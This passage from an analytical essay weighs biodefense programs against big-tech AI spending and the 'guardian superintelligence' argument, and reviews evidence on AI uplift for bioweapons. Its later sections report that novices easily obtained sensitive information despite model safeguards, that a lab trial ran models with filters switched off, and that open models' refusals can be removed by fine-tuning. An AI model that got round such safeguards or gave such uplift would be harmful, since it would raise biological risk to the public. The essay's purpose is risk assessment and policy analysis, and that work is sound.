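Marani's data cover only epidemics that have happened, so Glennerster and colleagues had to decide how far to extend the curve. They capped severity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. The model counts any worse pandemic at that rate and leaves out the additional deaths.

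The cap is about 55 times COVID-19's intensity, which today would mean some 140 million deaths in a year. A pandemic ten times as deadly as COVID-19, the scale RAND had in mind, falls well below it. But the cap excludes the additional harm from pandemics that kill a tenth or half of humanity, which are the guardian argument's main concern.

The economists tested the cap by moving it:

| Worst epidemic counted | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Expected losses, $ billion a year | Gain from the vaccine program, $ billion |
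|---|---|---|---|
| Half the 1918 level | 8.9 | 494 | 402 |
| 1918 level | 17.8 | 712 | 504 |
| Twice the 1918 level | 35.6 | 836 | 624 |
| No cap below human extinction | 1,000 | 1,486 | 1,255 |

Removing the cap doubles the expected losses, and nearly all of the increase comes from deaths. Lost output hardly changes because the line fitted to five epidemics rises so slowly. Extending that line to an epidemic that killed everyone would put lost output at only about half of GDP. That estimate is implausible, and the economists had good reason to be wary of extending their curves so far.

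The uncapped row still uses the frequencies of natural disease, so it doesn't account for engineered pandemics. On the published curve, the annual chance of an epidemic at or above the 1918 level is about one in 1,800, and the annual chance of one that kills everybody is about one in 31,000. The second figure may be too high for natural pathogens, since a virus that kills its hosts very quickly often spreads less well. It could be far too low for engineered ones, because a designer can try to combine traits that tend not to evolve together. The model also uses the same chance of vaccine success at every severity, whereas an attacker might choose a pathogen for which vaccines are likely to fail.

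### Putting a price on extinction

Before COVID-19, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, had attempted the calculation that the cap leaves out. Snyder-Beattie is the same researcher who later priced the four pillars. Their formula is

cost per life-year saved = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the money spent, *N* the number of such events expected in a century, *L* the life-years lost in each, and *R* the share of the risk that the money removes.

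Millett and Snyder-Beattie use $250 billion for *C*, their estimate of the cost of keeping the world's human and animal health systems at minimum international standards for a century. The World Bank estimated that such systems would prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume the same 20 percent reduction in risk for ordinary attacks but only 1 percent for extinction, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design around the defenses. For *L*, they assume that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, which gives roughly 10^16 life-years.

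They estimate *N* in three ways. The first is an informal survey at a 2008 conference. The second starts from official estimates of laboratory accidents in dangerous flu research. They multiply these by eight to cover deliberate misuse and laboratories abroad, then assume that one resulting pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third extends the statistical pattern of deaths from terrorism and war to events that kill 5 billion people, and assumes that one such event in ten would lead to extinction.

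| Basis for the risk | Chance of extinction per century | $ per life-year, counting all future people | $ per life-year, discounted at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05 to 2 percent | 0.125 to 5 | 1,300 to 52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016 to 0.008 percent | 31 to 1,600 | 330,000 to 16 million |
| Terrorism and war | 0.005 to 0.014 percent | 18 to 50 | 190,000 to 500,000 |

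By the same formula, preventing small attacks that kill up to ten people costs $25 million to $250 million per life-year. Reducing extinction risk therefore looks more cost-effective, even on the most cautious estimate. This ranking is the most useful result because it doesn't depend on the $250 billion figure. It also supports spending on masks and pathogen-agnostic detection rather than another anthrax vaccine.

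The absolute prices are much less reliable. The estimates of *N* differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the one-in-10,000 assumption "somewhat arbitrary", and the 1 percent reduction is also a guess. The low prices in the third column come mainly from the enormous *L*. With a discount rate that largely ignores distant generations, only the survey gives prices below the $100,000 per life-year that rich countries usually accept for health care. Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people already alive, so a fair comparison with it should too. If 8 billion people each lose 50 years, every price in the third column rises 25,000-fold. The survey then gives about $3,000 to $125,000 per life-year, and the war and terrorism estimate gives $450,000 to $1.25 million.

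Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended further research before anyone spent large sums based on their estimates. They also warned that the two based on past events leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons.

That omission matters for the choice between waiting and hurrying. In the invented example from the start, waiting was safer as long as the background hazard stayed below about 0.39 percent a year. The historical curve gives 0.056 percent a year for all pandemics at least as severe as 1918, so natural pandemics are not a reason to rush. The highest pandemic estimate in the 2008 survey, for extinction from an engineered pandemic, is about 0.02 percent a year. That risk would have to be nearly 20 times higher for biology alone to reach the threshold, though the vaccine factories would be worth building even if it were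 not.

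## What the AI build-out costs and how the sums compare

Ten years of the Apollo Program for Biodefense would cost about $100 billion. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent more than twice that on capital expenditure in the three months from July to September 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* by the technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026). The implications of this comparison are much less clear, since the companies are not buying protection from pandemics.

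### What the companies have spent and plan to spend

The table gives each company's capital expenditure for the quarter and its forecasts for the whole of 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Company | July to September 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | at least 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
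| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **210.2** | **about 640** | **720–740** |

After the first quarter, the Financial Times put the four companies' combined plans at about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. The October forecasts center on $730 billion, the figure used below.

These numbers are not equally reliable. American auditors check a company's annual accounts in full but give quarterly results a lighter review. The 2025 total therefore rests mostly on audited accounts, although Microsoft's financial year ends in June. The roughly $515 billion that the four companies spent in the first nine months of 2026 comes from their quarterly reports, such as Meta (2026). The remaining $205 billion to $225 billion is still only planned, and the forecasts have risen by about $90 billion since January.

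Counts differ slightly because they use different definitions. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, the Financial Times counted $207 billion for the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Most of the gap with Fitzgerald's total probably comes from Amazon's finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases.

None of the four has given a total for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the large data-center operators, possibly a wider group than these four. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centers in Tennessee, plans to raise its spending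 from $88.1 billion this year to $278 billion next year. These are second-hand forecasts, so they indicate the direction of spending more reliably than the amount.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute (the chips, buildings and power that AI needs). CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect roughly $600 billion of total compute spending by 2030, which would average $120 billion a year over five years. Outsiders cannot yet check the figure against a prospectus because OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

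Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and has signed contracts for far more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds up the named deals to between $782 billion and $807 billion, with some running as late as 2036. That total mixes firm minimums with upper limits and estimates. Anthropic can cancel one deal worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

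Adding these contracts to the capital expenditure in the table would count some spending twice, because Anthropic's rent to Google, Amazon and Microsoft helps pay for data centers the table already includes. The four companies' yearly total is the best single figure, but it leaves out SpaceX, Oracle and every Chinese company. It also includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the quarter.

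### The sums side by side

At $730 billion a year, the four companies spend $2 billion a day. The table sets the main biodefense sums against that rate.

| Program | Cost, $ billion | Share of one year's AI spending | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie's masks, detection and building research, to the end of 2027 | under 1 | 0.14 percent | 12 hours |
| BARDA's budget for fiscal 2026 | 1.05 | 0.14 percent | 13 hours |
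| White House plan of 2021 | 6.5 to 9.3 a year | 0.9 to 1.3 percent | 3 to 5 days |
| Apollo Program | 10 a year | 1.4 percent | 5 days |
| New money for global preparedness, World Bank and WHO | 10.5 a year | 1.4 percent | 5 days |
| White House request of 2022 | 17.6 a year | 2.4 percent | 9 days |
| All global preparedness, World Bank and WHO | 31.1 a year | 4.3 percent | 16 days |
| Spare vaccine factories for the world | 60 once | 8 percent | 30 days |
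| Clean air in all American public buildings | 120 to 420 once | 16 to 58 percent | 2 to 7 months |

To match a yearly program, the companies would have to give up the stated period of spending every year. They would have to do so only once to match the vaccine factories, apart from about $5 billion a year to replace worn-out production lines. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the Apollo Program's yearly cost will fall to 1 percent of their total, or less than four days of spending. Clean air is the only item that stays large by this standard. Since the companies earn their money around the world, the global rows are a fairer comparison than the American ones.

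### Private returns and public goods

Shareholders and lenders are paying for the data centers because they expect a return. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled over the past year and Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew 48 percent. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion of it on serving customers. Much of its growth comes from businesses that use its models to write software and handle office work. Those businesses are not paying for protection from smallpox, so most of the $730 billion is not money that anyone has agreed to spend on an AI guardian.

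The return on this spending is uncertain. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for new equipment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13 percent in a day even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Unlike donors to civilization's defenses, these investors expect a profit, and they could withdraw if the profits don't come.

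Biodefense attracts little private money because much of it is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A sequencing network that detects an outbreak early protects people whether or not they paid for it, so few would pay voluntarily. Shops can sell masks individually, but the main reason to stockpile them for power plant operators is to keep the power on for everybody else, and the operators can't charge for that. The gap between $730 billion and $10 billion therefore partly reflects what companies can sell, and it would exist even if biodefense were the better investment for humanity.

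The protection a guardian superintelligence provided would also be a public good. If it prevented a pandemic, its owner could not charge each person it saved. Investors therefore have little commercial reason to build one for that purpose, and any protection would be a by-product of a system built to earn money in other ways. A company with a legal duty to consider the public is a partial exception. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That duty leaves the directors a lot of discretion and doesn't commit them to pandemic defense.

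The world can afford a $10 billion program, since four companies spend that much in a working week. A levy of 1.4 percent on their capital expenditure would pay for the Apollo Program. As with other taxes, companies would pass some of it on to customers or borrow a little more. But supporters could argue that AI developers should help pay for a danger that their models increase. The case for a levy depends on how much AI adds to the danger, which can't be judged from the size of the build-out.

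### How much of the spending to charge to superintelligence

A fair comparison would count only the AI spending that goes toward superintelligence, but the companies' public statements are a poor guide to how much that is. Fitzgerald counted how often executives mentioned superintelligence when discussing their results with investors, and found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, described Meta's quarter as progress toward "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". Taken literally, these statements would classify Meta's $140 billion, about 19 percent of the total, as spending on superintelligence and none of Alphabet's, although Alphabet trains some of the most capable models in the world. Zuckerberg was also describing consumer products, which may have little to do with superintelligence in the usual sense.

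Spending records are a better guide. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion, or 66 percent, of Anthropic's $8.95 billion first-half compute bill went to training, research and internal use. The share would be lower for the four big companies, because they rent out much of their capacity and use the rest to run search engines, online shops and social networks.

A rough estimate needs three numbers, two of them guesses:

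- About $650 billion of the $730 billion is left after subtracting the third of Amazon's spending that falls outside its cloud business. Even this includes a lot of ordinary computing.
- Between a quarter and two thirds of that might go to training and research on new models. The upper figure is Anthropic's share, and the lower one is a guess for companies with large ordinary businesses.
- Between a tenth and a half of the research might aim at superintelligence, in the sense that companies would not do it just to sell a better product next year. Both of these figures are guesses.

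Multiplying the low values gives about $16 billion a year, and multiplying the high values gives about $215 billion. Biodefense costs far less than the race to superintelligence at the high estimate, where the Apollo Program would cost about a twentieth as much, but not at the low estimate, which is slightly less than the yearly cost of the White House's 2022 request. The Apollo Program would cost more than the superintelligence effort only if less than 1.4 percent of the build-out served that effort, which seems unlikely but possible.

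Better data would make the second number more precise, but Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. More disclosure would not settle the third number, because one training run can produce both next year's product and a step toward superintelligence. Any division of its cost between the two is a convention, as it is when a farmer divides the feed bill for a flock between wool and meat.

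The commercial motive and the superintelligence motive may not be separate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, an analyst could fairly count Anthropic's whole compute bill as spending on superintelligence, because paying customers help fund the research, or count none of it, because the company would have to do the same research to stay in business. Amazon or Microsoft might buy most of the same chips under either assumption, since their customers already want more capacity than the two companies can supply.

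### What the next dollar buys

A government or charity only has to decide where its own next dollar would do the most good, since the $730 billion belongs to other people.

If a government gives $10 billion to AI companies this year, and progress depends on total spending, superintelligence arrives about five days sooner. The only gain is that the world spends five fewer days facing the background hazard without a guardian. At the 0.6 percent annual hazard in the invented example from the start, those five days carry a risk of about 0.008 percent. A biodefense program that also cost $10 billion a year and cut the hazard from 0.6 to 0.3 percent would avert 0.3 percentage points of risk in a year, more than 30 times as much per dollar.

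Five days are 1.4 percent of a year, so the gift to AI companies removes 1.4 percent of one year's hazard, however large the hazard is. The program does more if it removes a larger share, and in the example it removes half. If only 0.1 of the 0.6 points were biological and the program removed all of that, it would still remove 17 percent of the hazard, about 12 times as much as the gift.

People who expect superintelligence to cure disease and aging will reply that this leaves out most of what the five days are worth. Bostrom gives most weight to the 170,000 people who die every day. If a superintelligence ended all those deaths, five days would save 850,000 lives, more than three times the 240,000 deaths a year that Glennerster and colleagues expect from pandemics on the historical record. Biodefense could match that only by preventing much rarer and larger disasters. Saving 850,000 of the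 8 billion people alive is worth as much as cutting the yearly chance of human extinction by about 0.01 percentage points. The highest estimate of extinction risk from pandemics in the 2008 expert survey was about 0.02 percent a year, so a program would have to remove roughly half of that risk to match the five days. The choice depends heavily on how likely engineered pandemics are and on whether a superintelligence would end most deaths soon after its launch.

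Even five days is too generous an estimate, because AI companies are limited by the supply of computing capacity rather than by money. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeds supply. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, even though it says it is short of compute. Another $10 billion would probably go unspent or raise the price of chips for everyone. In biodefense, by contrast, Congress gave BARDA about a ninth of one year's estimated need, so extra money would pay for projects that officials have planned but cannot start.

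Returns also diminish in both fields, but so far they have fallen much less in biodefense. In the vaccine model, the first $30 billion spent on factories produces a gain of $303 billion, and the next $30 billion produces a gain of about $200 billion. Investors have already funded the most promising AI projects, so public money would go to whatever they left unfunded.

This argument defeats the case for subsidizing superintelligence as a form of biodefense, but hardly anyone proposes that. Supporters of the guardian argument usually want governments to avoid slowing the companies down, which costs the treasury nothing. The downside of that policy is the added danger from moving faster, which isn't measured in dollars. Slowing down would also make people wait longer for useful products, though today's systems could stay on sale during a pause in training stronger ones.

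For a philanthropist who cares about both routes, the best alternative to funding biodefense is probably funding research on making AI safe. In the invented example, launching a superintelligence today carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a research grant that cut this to 9.7 percent would do as much good as a year of the biodefense program. Nobody knows how much that reduction would cost, so the example only shows which comparison is worth making.

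Companies can also give compute instead of cash. Anthropic has offered Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab support worth up to £100 million, about $134 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. If the whole offer were credits, serving them would cost Anthropic about $20 million. But Anthropic has more demand than capacity, so the lab's work might displace paying customers, and the offer could cost the company nearly its full value in lost revenue.

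### What a guardian would still need

A superintelligence might design a vaccine within an hour of reading a new virus's genome, but someone would still have to test the vaccine, make billions of doses, ship them and persuade people to accept them. Buildings would still need filters, and nurses masks that already fit. Most of the money in the biodefense plans goes toward things like these, so it is hard to see a superintelligence as a substitute for the plans.

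In the vaccine model, removing the risk that no vaccine works is worth about three times as much if the factories to make vaccines already exist. Glennerster and colleagues assume a 20 percent chance that no vaccine works, so a guardian that removed this risk would raise the expected benefit of vaccines by about a quarter. If the world waits until the next pandemic to build factories, the benefit would rise from $246 billion to about $308 billion, a gain of $62 billion. If the factories are already built, it would rise from $785 billion to about $981 billion, a gain of $196 billion.

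A guardian would help less with masks and ventilation, because engineers already know how to make them. It would also face limits unrelated to intelligence, such as the two weeks or so people need to build immunity after a vaccine dose. An AI might predict side effects well enough to shorten vaccine trials, but regulators would first want to see that its predictions match the results of ordinary trials.

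But a superintelligence might make delivery itself much cheaper. In the vaccine model, only 30 percent of the factory capacity can start immediately, and another 40 percent has to switch over first. A guardian that could fit its vaccine to whatever production lines exist could do the same job with 30 to 70 percent of the capacity, saving $18 billion to $42 billion of the $60 billion in factory costs. It might also invent doses that need no freezer, drugs that a pharmacy could make on the spot, or robots that build factories without waiting for scarce technicians. A guardian that stopped every attack before it happened would need few of these things, but it would require close control over the world's laboratories.

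Such savings are plausible but too small to pay for the build-out. Even if superintelligence made the vaccine factories free, it would save $60 billion, which the four companies spend in a month. Lower costs would matter more for access, since cheap doses could reach countries that now wait years for them.

The reply also depends on how quickly the guardian could act. On Snyder-Beattie's assumptions, defenders would have only about a month between detecting a pathogen and nearly everyone catching it. A guardian that could design, build and staff a factory within a week would make most advance stocks unnecessary. One that took six months would need those stocks as much as governments do now, and someone would have to buy them before the guardian arrived.

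## How much biological risk narrow defenses could remove

Buying masks, clean air and vaccine factories before any guardian arrives makes most sense if they would remove a large share of the danger. That share depends partly on how much AI adds to the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, described research on this question as at an early stage and often speculative. Since then, researchers have tested AI models on laboratory troubleshooting, watched novices use them while doing real lab work, and used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

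### Troubleshooting on paper

For years biosecurity experts were reassured that would-be attackers would lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. An attacker with only textbooks would get stuck. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether AI models have some of this knowledge. Each of its 322 questions describes or shows a virology experiment that went wrong and asks why. A question often lists about ten answers, of which one to five are right, and a test-taker must identify all the right ones to get credit.

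SecureBio tested three dozen experts only on questions from their own specialties, and they still averaged 22 percent. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45 percent in early 2025, as Moulange told Wiblin. By May 2026 the newest models scored 55 to 61 percent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

A high score shows that a model can diagnose a problem described by experts who know which details matter. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong. The test also involves no physical work.

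Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices directly, though only at a computer. The novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain part of the novices' advantage. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them, which suggests that novices did not make full use of the models. Almost 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

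### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial of physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone got a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

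Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). But on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and that group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

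So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. It was still far bigger than the two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which had eight and ten participants.

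The trial was easier than a real attack in several ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment, split the work into separate tasks, and stopped well short of producing or spreading anything dangerous. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and the participants had no specialized biology tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

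Novices may also have failed because the models gave them bad advice, a problem that developers know how to reduce. SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Better models would do little for novices who lacked only manual skill. That skill may matter less too, since GPT-5 has already run 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory, as Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reported in April 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. Governments would learn more from repeating the trial with current models than from another benchmark.

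Moulange thinks that trials with novices study the wrong people. He expects AI to give the most help to people who have real skill but cannot yet do everything themselves. In Anthropic's own tests with PhD-level biologists, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave little help with weapons-relevant tasks, Claude Opus 4 gave meaningful help, and Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the limit that the company had set in advance. Anthropic designed these tests and has a stake in them, though a result that forces it to add safeguards does not make it look good. But an attack also requires a motive. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

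### Viruses designed with AI

Biological design tools can propose something new, while chatbots mostly repackage what people already know. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used these tools to design whole genomes. Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team chose a tiny, well-studied one with 11 genes as a template and trained the Evo models further on 14,466 related genomes. According to the Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), they built and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. Each of the 16 had between 67 and 392 mutations that its closest natural relative lacks.

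Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported that some of the new phages killed bacteria faster than the template did. This is narrower than Moulange's claim that the new phages outperformed the best natural phages ever found. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, praised the engineering but complained that the team had not compared its models with explicit baselines. Without such baselines, it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed beyond what careful variation on a known virus would have achieved.

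The experiment also can't show that AI could design a virus dangerous to people. The researchers excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data and filtered the designs to keep the same host as the template. A human virus has to survive an immune system and pass from person to person, and the experiment tested neither because it used dishes of bacteria. Excluding data probably does little more than delay the risk. Moulange said in January 2026 that undoing this kind of exclusion in a freely downloadable model cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and he expected the cost to fall to thousands within two years.

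Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses jump between species, takes a position between alarm and dismissal in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but that it cannot invent a virus from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make one. In the related task of designing proteins that stick to a target, he says, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half worked in 2025, so a small team can now do what once took a large one. He considers the biologists Claus Wilke and David Bellamy too dismissive of the danger, though both know AI and virus design well.

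He also doubts that slowing down frontier models would hold back biological threats the way it would hold back cyberattacks. If he is right, a pause in the race to superintelligence would leave much of the design problem unsolved, and governments would need defenses either way.

Skeptics often argue that an attack requires many steps, all of which must succeed. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50 percent chance of working, so the whole chain succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. She concludes that help with a few steps leaves the odds extremely low. But if help improved every step 1.4-fold, the central estimate from the laboratory trial, the chance of success at each step would rise from 50 to 70 percent and the chance of completing all seven from 0.8 to 8.2 percent, about ten times as high. Nobody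 knows whether that estimate applies to every step, and the physical ones might improve much less. Attackers can also repeat a failed step, as the novices in the trial could, so the whole chain is more likely to succeed than this calculation implies.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

No experiment can measure the chance of an attack, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. They estimated the yearly chance, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The study gives the experts' results and describes the superforecasters' as similar.

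The institute ran a second survey around the laboratory trial, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The event they forecast was slightly broader than in the first survey, because $1 trillion in damage also counted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what respondents expected before seeing the trial's results and how they revised their forecasts afterward.

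| Survey | Assumption | Median yearly chance, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, 46 experts | None | 0.3 |
| 2025 study | AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 |
| 2025 study | AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25 |
| 2025 study | The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4 |
| Trial survey, 77 people | None, before the results | 0.3 |
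| Trial survey, 65 people | None, after the results | 0.2 |
| Trial survey | A repeat trial in which 25 percent succeed with AI and 5 percent without | 0.7 |
| Trial survey | A repeat trial in which 50 percent succeed | 1.3 |

The condition behind the 1.5 percent figure had already been met when the institute published it. Working with SecureBio, the institute had found that o3 could match a top team of virologists, which most respondents had not expected until after 2030. By their own reasoning, respondents should have raised their estimates to about 1.5 percent. But the second panel, surveyed after SecureBio had published o3's score, again estimated 0.3 percent. The two panels differed, and some respondents may not have known about the score. People may also overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds.

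A quarter of the second panel's members put the chance at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The trial's results then surprised most of them. The median respondent had expected 27 percent of novices to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. Virologists overestimated the most, at 40 and 30 percent, and superforecasters the least, at 16 and 8 percent. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. Moulange's estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026, 1 to 2 percent, is five to ten times the panel's final median.

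Respondents predicted that only 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated it in laboratory work, so it is unclear whether these predictions are too low or too high.

None of these percentages can be used as the background hazard in the invented example from the start, because that example concerned catastrophe for humanity, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a much smaller disaster.

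The 2025 study's results on safeguards are more encouraging. The package cut the median risk estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, removing about two thirds of the estimated risk and nearly 90 percent of what AI had added. The package required AI companies to keep the weights of their best models private and prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. It also required large economies to make DNA companies screen orders and customers.

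Governments have put only part of that in place. The United States announced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations. Meanwhile, companies keep releasing capable models that anyone can download. In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that its model refused or deflected 88.9 percent of harmful requests of all kinds, and claimed this was the best rate among comparable open models. Moulange says that users of an open model can remove its refusals with simple further training.

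### What "most of the protection" could mean

Supporters of narrow defenses who promise "most" of a guardian's biological protection could mean preventing most of the attacks, most of the expected deaths, or most of the risk of extinction. Suppose the next century would bring ten engineered epidemics that each kill a million people, plus a 1 percent chance of one that kills all 8 billion. The expected toll is 10 million deaths from the smaller epidemics and 80 million from the large one. A program that stopped only nine of the smaller epidemics would prevent about 90 percent of the attacks, a tenth of the expected deaths, and none of the extinction risk. A program that halved the extinction risk but let every smaller epidemic happen would prevent 44 percent of the expected deaths.

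The defenses with a price differ in the same way. DNA screening and AI safeguards reduce the number of attacks. Vaccine factories reduce deaths once an outbreak has started, but in the economists' model they remove less than a tenth of the total harm. Snyder-Beattie designed his stockpile of respirators to keep society running in the worst case. Experts in the survey forecast that safeguards and screening together would prevent most large epidemics, but this result covers only the number of epidemics, and half of that package is regulation of AI companies. Neither published summary gives forecasts for masks, clean air or early detection.

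The number of lives the safeguards save also depends on how deadly each epidemic is. If each epidemic kills 100,000 people, lowering the yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points saves an expected 850 lives a year. If each killed 21.3 million, the higher estimate for COVID-19, the same reduction would save about 181,000 lives a year.

The table below rates each defense against five threats. "Measured" means someone has tested the effect or an important part of it, "modeled" means it comes from a calculation with stated inputs, and "assumed" means it rests on judgment, including expert forecasts.

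| Threat | Reusable respirators | Sequencing for early warning | Clean air in buildings | Spare vaccine factories | DNA order screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Strong for wearers (filtering measured, use assumed) | About a month's warning (modeled) | 30 to 75 percent less transmission with ideal use (modeled) | Vaccination ends about seven months sooner (modeled) | No effect, since nobody orders the virus |
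| One engineered respiratory virus | Same barrier (filtering measured, use assumed) | About a month's warning (modeled) | Probably similar (assumed) | Good unless the designer defeats vaccines (assumed) | Stops some attempts (assumed) |
| Slow, symptomless virus | Little until somebody raises the alarm (assumed) | The alarm that other defenses need (modeled) | Works before anyone knows (assumed) | Late for people already infected (assumed) | Stops some attempts (assumed) |
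| Several releases at once | One mask covers all airborne releases (filtering measured, use assumed) | Finds each one, with more work (assumed) | Covers all airborne releases (assumed) | Vaccines compete for capacity (assumed) | More orders to catch (assumed) |
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly too weak (assumed) | Ordinary sequencing may not read mirror-image DNA (assumed) | Needs at least a 1,000-fold reduction, with untested methods (assumed) | Unknown, since immune systems may not respond (assumed) | Probably little (assumed) |

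Sixteen of the 25 cells are based only on assumptions. Only the respirator column contains measurements, and these cover how well respirators filter, not whether a population would wear them. The modeled cells are mostly in the row for natural pandemics, the threat least relevant to the guardian argument. A comprehensive program could cheaply gather evidence for many of the other cells, for instance by sealing volunteers in converted buildings and releasing harmless test particles outside.

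### Would barriers and early warning be enough?

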